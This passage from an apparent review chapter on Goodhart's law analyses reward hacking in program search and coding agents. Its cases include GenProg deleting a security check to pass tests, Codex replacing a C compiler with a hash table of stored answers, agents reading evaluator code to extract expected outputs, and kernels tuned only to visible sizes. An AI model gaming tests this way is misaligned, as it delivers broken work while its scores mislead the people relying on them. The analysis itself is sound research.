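Later papers use these labels differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats the causal type as a generalisation of the regressional one. Its example is selecting long answers because length and quality both come from being informative. Under the 2018 definitions this isn't causal Goodhart, because nobody intervenes on anything. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) defines the regressional type as a correlation that degrades under optimisation pressure, which is close to the 2018 definition of all four types together. It also classes faked output as extremal, although this looks more like metric manipulation. Describing what the program did is therefore more useful than giving the label.

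### A score made of goal and error

A simple model shows how much selection costs. Write

score = goal + error

and give every candidate a goal value and an error, drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the best of 100 candidates has an expected score of 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Goal and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of this, and the expected goal is 1.77. The best of 10,000 has an expected score of 5.45, again half error, with an expected goal of 2.72.

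As the search grows, the score of the selected candidate overstates the goal by more, but the goal keeps rising too. Selecting by the score is less efficient than selecting by the goal itself. Picking the best of 100 candidates by the goal would give an expected goal value of 2.51, and picking by the score takes about 3,000 candidates to match that.

For normal distributions with other variances, Gao and colleagues state the general rule: the goal's share of any rise in the score is

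Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

If the error's standard deviation is half the goal's, four fifths of the improvement is real.

The correlation between score and goal among the best candidates can understate the benefit of selecting harder. In the example with equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 over all candidates, about 0.30 in the top 1%, and 0.22 in the top 0.01%. It falls because the best candidates have similar scores, so the differences that remain between them are mostly noise. But moving from the top 1% to the top 0.01% still improves the expected goal.

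### When errors can be huge

Under a normal distribution, large errors are extremely rare. An error above 10 standard deviations is about 4 × 10¹⁶ times less likely than one above 5. Under a power law, which has a heavy tail, doubling the threshold always divides the probability of exceeding it by the same modest factor, such as 5.7. Heavy-tailed errors can completely change the result of selecting for a high score.

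El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what happens as selection by the score becomes stricter. The results in this table assume that goal and error are independent:

| Goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising; its correlation with the score falls to zero, very slowly |
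| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off below its maximum |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its average before selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | The correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than the goal's | The correlation becomes negative |

Selection can make the correlation between score and goal negative among the survivors. Suppose the score is the goal plus an error, the goal is between 0 and 1, and only candidates scoring above 10 survive. A candidate with a goal of 1 needs an error above 9, and one with a goal of 0 needs an error above 10. If the errors follow a power law, the average error above a cutoff is a fixed multiple of the cutoff, say 5/3. Survivors with a goal of 1 therefore score 1 + 15 = 16 on average, while those with a goal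 of 0 average about 16.7 because they needed a larger error to pass the cutoff.

As the cutoff rises, the average goal value among the survivors falls back towards the average for all candidates. With this power law and a cutoff of 10, a candidate with a goal value of 1 is 1.3 times as likely to survive as one with a goal value of 0. With a cutoff of 100, it is only 1.025 times as likely, so selecting by score is almost the same as choosing at random.

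El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn, based on their bounded cases, that if score and goal have a correlation of 0.99 over all candidates, selecting fewer than the top 14% may be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This warning is far too cautious for normal errors. It is also too cautious for some heavy tails. In one of their examples with power laws on both sides, selection became harmful only around the top one in four million.

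#### When goal and error are linked

Independence is a doubtful assumption for programs. A program that writes "all tests passed" into the results file has a very large error and probably does none of the real work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has its heaviest tail where the goal is lowest. In that case, selecting ever more strictly by the score drives the expected goal towards minus infinity.

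*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and classifies cases mainly by where the expected goal ends up. There is no Goodhart effect if the expected goal reaches its maximum and the score stays informative. The effect is benign if the expected goal reaches its maximum but the correlation between score and goal falls to zero. It is weak if the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if the expected goal falls to its minimum.

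They show that normally distributed goals and errors remain benign even when correlated, as long as the goal varies more than the error. The 2024 paper used "weak" and "strong" differently, to describe a correlation near zero and a negative correlation, respectively. A uniform goal with a power-law error is therefore strong by the older definition but weak by the newer one, because the goal falls to its average, not its minimum.

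In their strong case, the goal can't go below zero, and errors tend to be larger when the goal is smaller. The expected goal falls in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the score a candidate has to beat and a larger b means a thinner tail. Doubling m divides the expected goal by 4 if b = 3, and by 16 if b = 5. A thinner tail therefore does more harm here, whereas it does less harm when goal and error are independent. This is only one constructed example, but it shows that thin tails alone don't make a score safe.

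#### Why a penalty may not help

The KL penalty common in PPO and GRPO keeps a model close to its old behaviour, but it may not limit the damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines this penalty, again assuming that goal and error are independent. As Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise the result, when the error has heavy tails, there is always a policy (a way of choosing outputs) with an arbitrarily high score, a small penalty and a low true reward.

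Suppose the original model produces an output with an error of a million once in 10¹² attempts. Raising this to once in a thousand adds 1,000 to the average score. The KL divergence is only about 0.02, because it multiplies the logarithm of this billionfold increase by the new probability of one in a thousand. The other 99.9% of outputs stay the same, so average performance on the goal hardly changes. This would not work if the errors were normally distributed, because an error of a million would be so improbable that even the logarithm of the increase would be enormous. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of some reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers, and found them consistent with light tails, so this failure was a possibility they had not observed.

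A pass rate always lies between 0 and 1, so its error can't be heavy-tailed. The error in a measured speed-up can be heavy-tailed, because a program that stops the clock early may appear a million times faster. KernelFoundry's score limits how much such a program can gain by giving no extra credit for speed beyond a target. But a bounded error can still be as large as the score's whole range, as candidate B's is on large numbers.

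### Programs that pass for different reasons

With a pass-or-fail score, all the passing programs tie, and what matters is how many of them pass for the right reason. Suppose a search generates 100,000 candidates. Twenty implement the rule, 60 memorise the visible tests, and the rest fail. A passing candidate is then right with probability

20 / (20 + 60) = 25%

Choosing a program that passes the tests is much better than picking a candidate at random, which would be right one time in 5,000. But a search that stops at its first passing program will still return a memoriser three times out of four. Generating a million candidates from the same source doesn't improve these odds, because it produces 200 correct programs and 600 memorisers.

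Now run the 80 passing candidates on fresh tests that every correct program passes and 5% of memorisers survive by luck. Three memorisers remain, and a surviving candidate is right with probability 20/23, or 87%. Equivalently, the odds of 1 to 3 improve by a factor of 20, which is one divided by the memorisers' survival rate. (This requires the tests to be really fresh, so a search that has already used them to choose candidates can't count on the same factor.)

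The chance that a surviving program is right also depends on how hard the rule is to find. If only two candidates in 100,000 implement it, instead of the original twenty, a program that passes the same fresh tests has a 40% chance of being right. Fresh tests only remove programs that answer them wrongly. If twenty candidates implement the rule but ten more report a pass regardless of the test, the chance drops from 87% to 61%, and no number of fresh tests can raise it above 67%.

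Training on the score doesn't automatically correct the mix of right and wrong programs among those that pass, either. If training made every passing program 1,000 times more likely, the model would pass 80% of the time and be right 20% of the time. Being right 20% of the time would be a huge improvement on the 0.02% before training, but most of the passing programs would still be worthless. In practice the proportions will also shift, probably towards whichever kind of program is easier for the model to write.

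### Reward models and the fall after the peak

The best-known measurements of a goal getting worse under optimisation come from 2022 work on language models. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and its prediction is then used as the score for training another model. Asking people for enough judgements to track the goal throughout optimisation would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters and defined its score as the goal.

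The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to serve as proxies. They used 90% of the labels for training and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by PPO, and recorded how the gold score changed.

They measured the amount of optimisation as d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed these curves:

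best-of-n: gold = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold = d (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, peak and then fall. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, chosen here only for illustration, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 with a gold score of 1.25, and is back at zero when d = 5.

For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

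An answer that beats a share F of the model's answers is nF^(n−1) times as likely to be the winner of n draws as to be a single draw. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners. For winners, log F averages −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, which is 3.6 for n = 100 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Best-of-n therefore over-optimises slowly as n grows. In the illustration above, the gold score peaks at about n = 1,400 but doesn't return to zero until n is about 200 billion.

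Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It held over the larger range, which is stronger evidence for the curve than a good fit to the original data would be. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined more gently. Proxies of every size did barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The six-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

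Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same point. The two methods looked similar when the gold score was plotted against the proxy's score, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. KL is therefore a poor measure for comparing methods. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence and had about the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

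The goal-plus-error model shows that normally distributed errors can't explain a falling gold score if they are independent of the goal. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy trained on examples where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They also calculate that splitting the training into k equal rounds, and collecting new comparisons and retraining the proxy between rounds, raises the final gold score by βd log k if α and β stay the same and the rounds' distances add up to d.

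#### What has changed since

Beirami and colleagues showed in 2024 that the KL formula is only an upper bound when answers can tie, as they can with test scores. If half of a model's programs pass and the score is pass or fail, best-of-n can at most remove the failures. The divergence then never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that scoring each answer conservatively, for example by the lowest score from several reward models, nearly eliminated the decline for best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that combining reward models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the models share some errors. Rafailov and colleagues found similar declines in 2024 for methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The decline therefore isn't limited to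 the 2022 set-up, but its constants were measured on models of the GPT-3 generation.

Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial effects because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy. They warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models. Some agents can now manipulate the score. In the recorded runs Belenky and colleagues study, agents that had been told to cheat read the evaluator's source code to extract the expected outputs. A smooth curve fitted to weaker models is little help in predicting when a stronger one will do this.

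The curves also describe a proxy that is a learned network rather than a test suite. They are more relevant to program search when another model judges part of the score, such as the readability of the code.

### Stopping before the fall

If the goal rises before it falls, one could try to stop the search at the peak. Stopping early is only needed if the proxy can mislead the search. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues defined a proxy as hackable if there are two policies such that moving from one to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, and as unhackable otherwise.

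By this definition, the ten visible tests are hackable, because candidate B scores 1.0 but is wrong on every number above 10, while candidate A with t = 3.5 scores 0.7 and makes only three mistakes. If the search can only adjust A's constant t between 0 and 11, the tests are unhackable, because every mistake appears in them and a higher score always means fewer mistakes. Letting t go up to 500 makes them hackable again. With t = 500, A scores 0.6 and is wrong on 494 numbers, while with t = 1.5 it scores 0.5 and is wrong on only five.

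Skalse and colleagues proved that when a search can choose any policy, including every random mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. The theorem doesn't apply when the search chooses from a finite list of programs, so restricting what a search may produce can still help.

A hackable proxy doesn't always do harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often it does in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. They drew true rewards at random, built proxies at various distances from them, and optimised the proxies with increasing strength. The true reward ended below its earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments.

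They explain this geometrically, describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. Every reward is a linear function of these weighted frequencies, and the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Optimising the proxy moves the policy in a straight line until it hits a face, then along that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, even if that direction leads away from the goal.

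In a toy version for programs, x is the amount of real logic in a program and y is the number of special cases written for the tests. The score is x + y and the goal is x. Special cases take half as much room as logic, so the program has to fit within x + y/2 ≤ 1. Starting from an empty program, the steepest way to raise the score is to increase x and y equally, until both reach 2/3 and the program is full. The score is then 1.33. After that, the score can rise only by replacing logic with special cases, which ends at x = 0 and y = 2. This replacement raises the score to 2 and reduces the goal from 0.67 to 0.

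Karwowski and colleagues stop optimising when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. Here θ is the largest angle the true reward could make with the proxy. In the toy example, the score is the vector (1, 1) and the goal is (1, 0), so the angle is 45° and the threshold is 1. The score rises by 1.41 per unit of distance on the way to the limit and by 0.45 along it, so the rule stops the optimisation at the limit, exactly where the goal would begin to fall.

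With a correct θ, the rule prevented every such fall in the experiments, but it lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle might fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. If θ is too small, the protection may fail completely. Someone who can measure the true reward a few times can estimate θ, but for a program in real use this may be almost as hard as measuring the goal directly.

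### A gap, and a search that reaches it

None of these failures depends on gradients. Best-of-n computes no gradients, and it went past the peak in the 2022 experiments much as PPO did. Karwowski and colleagues used value iteration, which calculates each action's value without differentiating the reward.

A score can be gamed only if there is a way to raise it without serving the goal and the search is strong enough to find that way. If one candidate in a million exploits a fault in the evaluator, the chance of including at least one such program is 0.01% with 100 independent candidates and about 10% with 100,000. With three million, roughly the number of answers that the ES runs on Countdown scored for each model, the chance is 95%. An evaluator that has worked well for years on code written by people can therefore fail in the first week of an automated search.

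Independent sampling is also the weakest kind of search. If a partial exploit earns partial credit, a policy gradient will make it more common, and a text search will keep it as a parent for the next candidates. Either method may therefore find the complete exploit much sooner than independent sampling would.

A larger search can still serve the goal, because it finds more correct programs as well as more exploits. The danger is greatest when the search can't reach a correct program, because then every program that passes has gamed the score. Limiting the search makes it less likely to find an exploit, but also less likely to find a correct program. Closing the gap between the score and the goal avoids this tradeoff. STOKE's theorem prover would reject a table like candidate B no matter how many candidates the search had tried, because the table is wrong on inputs that the original program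 gets right.

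## Programs that pass the visible tests and fail elsewhere

Most searches, unlike STOKE's, check programs only with tests. A program can pass these without interfering with the evaluator, by getting right only what the tests measure. Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to automate bug fixing, years before language models could write whole programs.

### Fixing a bug by removing the feature

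GenProg repairs C programs by genetic programming. It starts with a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. Statements that run only during failing tests are the most likely to contain the bug, so GenProg edits those most often. An edit deletes a statement or copies one from elsewhere in the program, because a program that makes a mistake in one place often handles the same situation correctly in another. GenProg scores each edited program by a weighted count of the tests it passes, favours programs with higher scores when choosing which to combine and edit again, and stops when a version passes every test. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real software such as PHP and gzip.

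Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the 414 patches behind that result. Faults in the scoring scripts, which the next section covers, had let through 304 patches that gave a wrong output on at least one of GenProg's own tests. The other 110 patches, for 18 bugs, passed the tests, but only five of them, for two bugs, were correct.

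Of the 110 passing patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting one statement or block, or to inserting a single "return" or "exit". Typically, one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made the test pass. In libtiff, an image library, a check against integer overflow sometimes raised a false alarm. One test covered the false alarm, but no test required the check to catch a real overflow. The patches therefore passed by removing the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine. A patch for gzip stopped it from decompressing non-empty files.

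To find out how much GenProg's machinery contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. On the same 105 bugs, Kali found passing patches for 27 and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. Kali could fix some correctly because a few bugs do need a deletion. The researchers don't recommend Kali for repair, but its patches often point to the faulty lines, which helps a person find the bug.

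They also repaired the scoring scripts, added tests that the wrong patches failed, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced no patches at all.

One likely reason is that GenProg's edits could rarely produce a correct patch. A later system, SPR, had correct patches for 20 of the bugs among its candidates, and GenProg could have generated only three of those. The score also gave little guidance, because most of the bugs made only one test fail. The unrepaired program therefore already had a nearly perfect score, which left no partial progress to reward. Prophet, which prefers patches that resemble successful human ones, fixed 14 of the bugs correctly, so information from outside the tests helped. The benchmark was also harder than it looked, because 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to features.

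### A second test suite

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) made the comparison more systematic by using two independent test sets for each program, one to guide the repair and the other to judge it. The study used 998 buggy programs that students in an introductory course had submitted for six small C assignments. The instructor wrote one test set from the assignment's requirements. KLEE, a tool that works out which inputs exercise each branch of a program, generated most of the other set from a correct solution.

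The study tested GenProg, which evolves patches, and TrpAutoRepair, which tries random single edits. Both often produced patches that passed the tests used to make them but broke something else, and overall the tools were unlikely to raise the share of independent tests passed. When TrpAutoRepair patched a program that already passed most of its tests, the result was often worse than the original. The students also overfitted, although they could see only how many tests their programs had passed. The tools did no worse than the students.

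Tests that covered more of the program led to better patches, and the instructor's tests led to better patches than the generated tests did. By contrast, GenProg produced no patches for the 105 bugs in larger programs when it was given stronger tests. A plausible explanation is that the student programs are short, with reference solutions of 13 to 24 lines, so a few edits have a much better chance of reaching a correct version.

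Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) found that overfitting also occurs in systems that derive patches by analysing what the program's code means, rather than by trial and error. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that overfitting is a structural consequence of using tests as a partial description of correctness, so researchers can't expect to eliminate it. That seems right as long as tests are the only description available, but how often overfitting happens still depends on the tests and the search.

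### Thirty systems built from scratch

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a second test suite to coding agents, which are language models that can edit files, run commands and revise their work. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

The agent gets a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests that each check one feature. The held-out tests combine features. For the SQL database task, the visible tests check JOIN, GROUP BY and HAVING separately, and a held-out test might join two tables, group the result and filter the groups in a single query. The specification warns that the program will face such combinations, and the reference solution passes both sets. There are 59 visible and 93 held-out tests per task on average.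 Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

They made about 2,000 runs with three agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code (with Opus 4.6), and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. An outer search selected the version of the program for the agent to work on next. The Linear strategy always continues from the latest version. Autoresearch also works in a single chain but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE grows a tree of versions and extends the most promising one.

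Most combinations of agent and strategy scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between the two scores was about 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. With Codex, AIDE gave the best held-out score and Autoresearch gave the largest gap, but with OpenCode, AIDE gave the largest gap. No strategy was reliably safer, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the choice of strategy matters less than the model's ability.

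Three of SpecBench's four authors also helped write the paper that introduced AIDE, so they had some reason to want it to do well, but the results don't suggest that they favoured it. AIDE did badly with OpenCode and produced the benchmark's most blatant case of gaming.

#### A compiler made of answers

That case comes from the C compiler task. Codex ran the visible test programs through the GCC compiler and recorded what they printed. It stored the results in a 2,900-line table, indexed by a hash, which is a short code computed from each program's text. Codex's "compiler" hashes its input, looks up the stored output and emits machine instructions that print it. This is candidate B on a larger scale. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

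Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The compiler was much more useful than the table, but AIDE selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

The gap measures how much the visible score overstates the held-out score, so a small gap means little without the held-out score. The real compiler has a gap of 10 points and the table has one of 97, which is a sensible ordering. But a program that passes no tests has a gap of zero, and so did some of AIDE's attempts at this task, which were non-working compilers.

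#### Gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as gaming, on the grounds that the held-out tests add no new requirements. But weaker models had larger gaps, even though their visible scores were about as good as stronger models' scores. The same pattern would appear if the weaker models were simply less able, because combining features is harder than building them one at a time.

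Suppose an honest programmer writes features that each work 95% of the time, independently of one another. Tests of one feature then pass 95% of the time, tests that need four features pass 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time, and tests that need eight pass 66% of the time. The gap between the single-feature tests and the others is 14 points for four features and 29 for eight, without any gaming. Real faults aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but a gap of zero is too strict a standard for honest work.

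Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits like the table were rare. A more common failure was what they call feature isolation. One SQL database had separate code for each command and passed every visible test, but only 35% of the held-out ones. Its GROUP BY code, for instance, couldn't find columns that a JOIN had added. They say this wasn't deliberate reward hacking. Whether it counts as reward hacking doesn't depend on intent, but working code for each command is part of what the user wanted, so "overfitted" or "unfinished" describes this database better.

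One of their experiments helps separate the two explanations. They added visible tests that combined features and left the held-out tests unchanged. If an agent can build the combinations but had no incentive to, the gap should shrink. In the SQL task it fell from 35 points to 9, though this task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth nine points. In the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and in several others it barely moved, which suggests that the agents found those combinations too hard. The gap therefore reflects both gaming and inability, in proportions that vary by task.

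#### Larger programs and thinner tests

*SpecBench* reports in its abstract that the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, measured by the length of the reference solution. The body of the paper gives the figure as 27 and applies it to the 90th percentile of runs, so it describes bad cases rather than typical ones. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

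The larger tasks also had far fewer tests per line of code. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for a reference solution of 5,100 lines, and the long ones average 54 for 45,600 lines, so tests per thousand lines drop from about ten to about one. Zhao and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of tests. The experiment can't show whether large programs would still have large gaps if the number of tests grew in proportion to program length.

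#### The same problem under human supervision

Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It was developed independently of SpecBench. Its developers had used GCC's "torture" suite of more than 900 test programs, and the compiler passed all of them.

The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures were on invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The torture suite contains only valid programs, so passing it did not require the compiler to detect errors.

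The 14.5-point gap probably understates the problem, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests come from the torture suite and so weren't new to this compiler. If it passed all 150, it passed only about 66% of the others, which makes the gap about 31 points. The held-out tests also include 61 invalid programs, so an autonomous agent that neglected error checking could lose up to 20 points on this task even if it had no trouble combining features.

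### Faster alone but not in use

The same four researchers had earlier studied programs that already work and need to run faster. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, covers two benchmarks. KernelBench is about GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one neural-network operation on a graphics processor. For 43 of its tasks, the agent saw how fast its kernel ran on its own, and a private evaluation measured training speed with the kernel in a full model. For ten problems from ALE-Bench, which covers tasks such as scheduling and packing, the agent saw its score on a few cases, and the private evaluation used the full set.

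The agents ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, for 100 steps per task, with three runs of each. A result counted as reward hacking if the public measure improved and the private one didn't. This happened in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones. These rates include runs that used a countermeasure. In runs without it, the rates were 78.5% for KernelBench and 44.1% for ALE-Bench.

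Some of these cases are clearly gaming. One exploit turned off the calculation of gradients, which makes a kernel faster when timed alone but useless for training. Others handled only a narrow range of array shapes or changed the numerical precision for the whole program. But the rule also catches honest work. If an operation takes 2% of the training time, a kernel that runs it twice as fast shortens training by only 1%. Ordinary timing variation can hide a gain that small, and the rule counts any measured speed at or below the original as hacking. The paper doesn't break the 73.8% down by cause, so the share that was gaming is unknown.

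In the countermeasure, called retrospection, the model reviewed its own history of edits and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. Any warning went into later prompts. When the review ran after 15% of steps, the KernelBench rate fell to 61.5%, but at 10% and 20% of steps it stayed near 80%. There is no obvious reason for 15% to work when 10% and 20% don't, so chance may explain a good part of the drop. Running the review after every new best score reduced the rate to 59.1% on KernelBench but raised it to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

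### Code tuned to the visible sizes

Measuring the same kernel at a new size avoids some of this ambiguity. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) does this for ten scientific computing tasks on an Apple graphics processor. Each task has three visible problem sizes and one held-out size. A kernel's score is the geometric mean of the fractions of the hardware's maximum speed that it reaches at the three visible sizes, or zero if any output is wrong.

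The search was a simple evolutionary loop. In each round, a language model received the current best kernel and its results at each visible size, then wrote a new version. The new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher. Most tasks ran for ten rounds. Gallego ran the search with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. He measured performance at the held-out size only once, after the search ended.

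GPT-5.5's kernel for the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, ran 2.95 times as fast as the starting version on the visible sizes but only 0.23 times as fast on the held-out size. It was slower there because its code has special routines only for lengths of 32, 64 and 128, the three visible sizes, and uses a slow textbook method for every other length. That method needs about N operations for each output, where the starting version needed about log₂ N. At the held-out length of 256, that means about 256 operations per output instead of 8, or 32 times as much arithmetic.

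Opus 4.7 made a worse mistake in a program that draws random samples from a probability distribution. It wrote separate versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and sent everything else to the 32-dimension version. With 24 dimensions, the program treated 24 numbers as if there were 32 and produced wrong samples. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote versions for specific sizes but kept a general version for the others. Its program gave correct results at 24 dimensions, where it ran 17.6 times as fast as the starting version. The two programs had almost the same speed-up on the visible sizes, 10.6 and 10.7, so the speed-up didn't depend on the fault, and the fault didn't show in the visible score.

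#### Sixteen failures and their causes

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), Gallego's follow-up, adds 12 cryptography tasks. Over both sets of tasks, 53 of 65 searches produced a kernel at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting one on the visible settings. In 16 of the 53, or 30%, the kernel didn't reach that threshold on the held-out setting, or gave wrong results there. Gallego then went through all 16 to find out why:

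| Cause of the failure | Cases | Example | Visible speed-up | Held-out speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the visible settings, slow on others | 9 | A proof-checking routine | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Tuned to the visible settings, wrong on others | 2 | The random sampler | 10.6 | Wrong results |
| A method that suits only the visible data | 3 | Sorting numbers into buckets | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| A real improvement with no room to show | 2 | A simulation of waves | 1.26 | 1.00 |

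The proof-checking routine depends on a number called the degree, which was 2 in every visible setting and 3 in the held-out one. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for degree 2 and called it "the benchmark case" in its response. The task instructions forbade hard-coding such values, and the kernel met this rule by reading the degree at run time and then checking whether it was 2.

One of the nine slow kernels contains no special case. Opus 4.7 rewrote a multiplication routine that the program uses three times in the visible mode and 15 times in the held-out mode. With 15 copies, the processor ran out of registers for intermediate values, and the kernel slowed to 0.34 times its starting speed. The held-out mode never came up in the model's reasoning in ten rounds. The search never measured that mode, so slowing it down did not lower the score.

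The wave simulation is different because, at the held-out size, the starting program was already close to the limit of the machine's memory speed, so even a better kernel couldn't run noticeably faster.

Four more kernels had special cases for the held-out setting, because three of the task descriptions had revealed it by mistake. These four kernels passed the held-out check and count among the 37 successes. When Gallego removed the disclosures and ran those tasks again, all four special cases disappeared. For one of the kernels, speed on the held-out setting fell from 2.31 times that of the starting version to 0.68 times.

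The study is small, with one chip and one search for each combination of model and task. If the 53 kernels are treated as independent, 16 failures are compatible with a true failure rate from about 20% to 44%. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, the proof-checking routine failed again by almost the same margin but with a different special case, and one of the other visible improvements didn't recur.

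#### How little feedback a search needs

Gallego also worked out how far anyone can trust a visible score after a search has used it. Suppose the N visible settings are a random sample of those in real use, and scores lie in a range of width B. If the search receives k bits of feedback in total, then with probability at least 1 − β no candidate's visible score exceeds its true average by more than

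r = B √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N )

A search that learns only whether each candidate beat the previous best receives one bit per round. With ten rounds, three settings and β = 0.05, r is 1.33B, which is more than the whole range, so the formula guarantees nothing. Reducing r to a tenth of the range would take about 530 settings.

A large r doesn't prove that a score is inflated, but a second theorem describes a search that inflates it using only these one-bit answers. Suppose that odd and even sizes are equally common in real use, and a program is fast on odd sizes and slow on even ones. If it beats a neutral program on the tests, the tests must contain more odd sizes than even ones. The search can repeat this comparison for many pairs of groups, then build a program that is fast on the group in each pair that appears more often in the tests. This program scores above average on the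 tests but is exactly average in real use.

The theorem applies only with at least eight visible settings, so it doesn't strictly cover tasks with three. The language models also didn't need anything so elaborate, because the feedback listed their results for each setting separately.

### What each study counts as gaming

The failure rates in these studies aren't comparable, because each study uses a different definition:

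| Study | What it counts | What else this includes |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Patches that pass every test but don't fix the bug | Little, since they analysed each patch |
| Smith and colleagues | Patches that pass one set of tests and fail part of another | Honest but incomplete repairs |
| Zhao and colleagues | The difference between visible and held-out pass rates | Features that fail together because the task is hard |
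| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | A public gain with no private gain | Real gains too small to show in full use |
| Gallego | A visible speed-up of at least 1.05 that doesn't carry over | Real gains with no room to show, which the audit then identifies |

Which programs count as failures also depends on the cutoff. Three of Gallego's 16 failures ran 1.01 or 1.02 times as fast as the starting version on the held-out setting. All three would count as real gains under the rule in the self-improving agents study, although one was tuned to the visible sizes. Under the same rule, the wave simulation could count as reward hacking because its held-out speed-up was 1.00.

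The denominators also differ. Gallego's 30% is a share of the kernels that improved on the visible settings, while the 73.8% for KernelBench is a share of all optimisations, including any that found no improvement. Counting Gallego's kernels by cause instead of by failed transfer gives 15 of 53, or 28%. Nine were slow outside the visible settings, two were wrong there, and four had special cases for the disclosed settings. This total is close to 30% only by coincidence, because it leaves out five of the 16 failures and adds four apparent successes.

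The reason a program fails outside the visible tests may not matter much to someone deciding whether to use it, because an unfinished SQL database and one built to game the tests both return wrong answers. The reason does matter for choosing a remedy, because additional tests helped when the agent could do the work but had no incentive to, and did little when it couldn't.

### Whether longer search makes it worse

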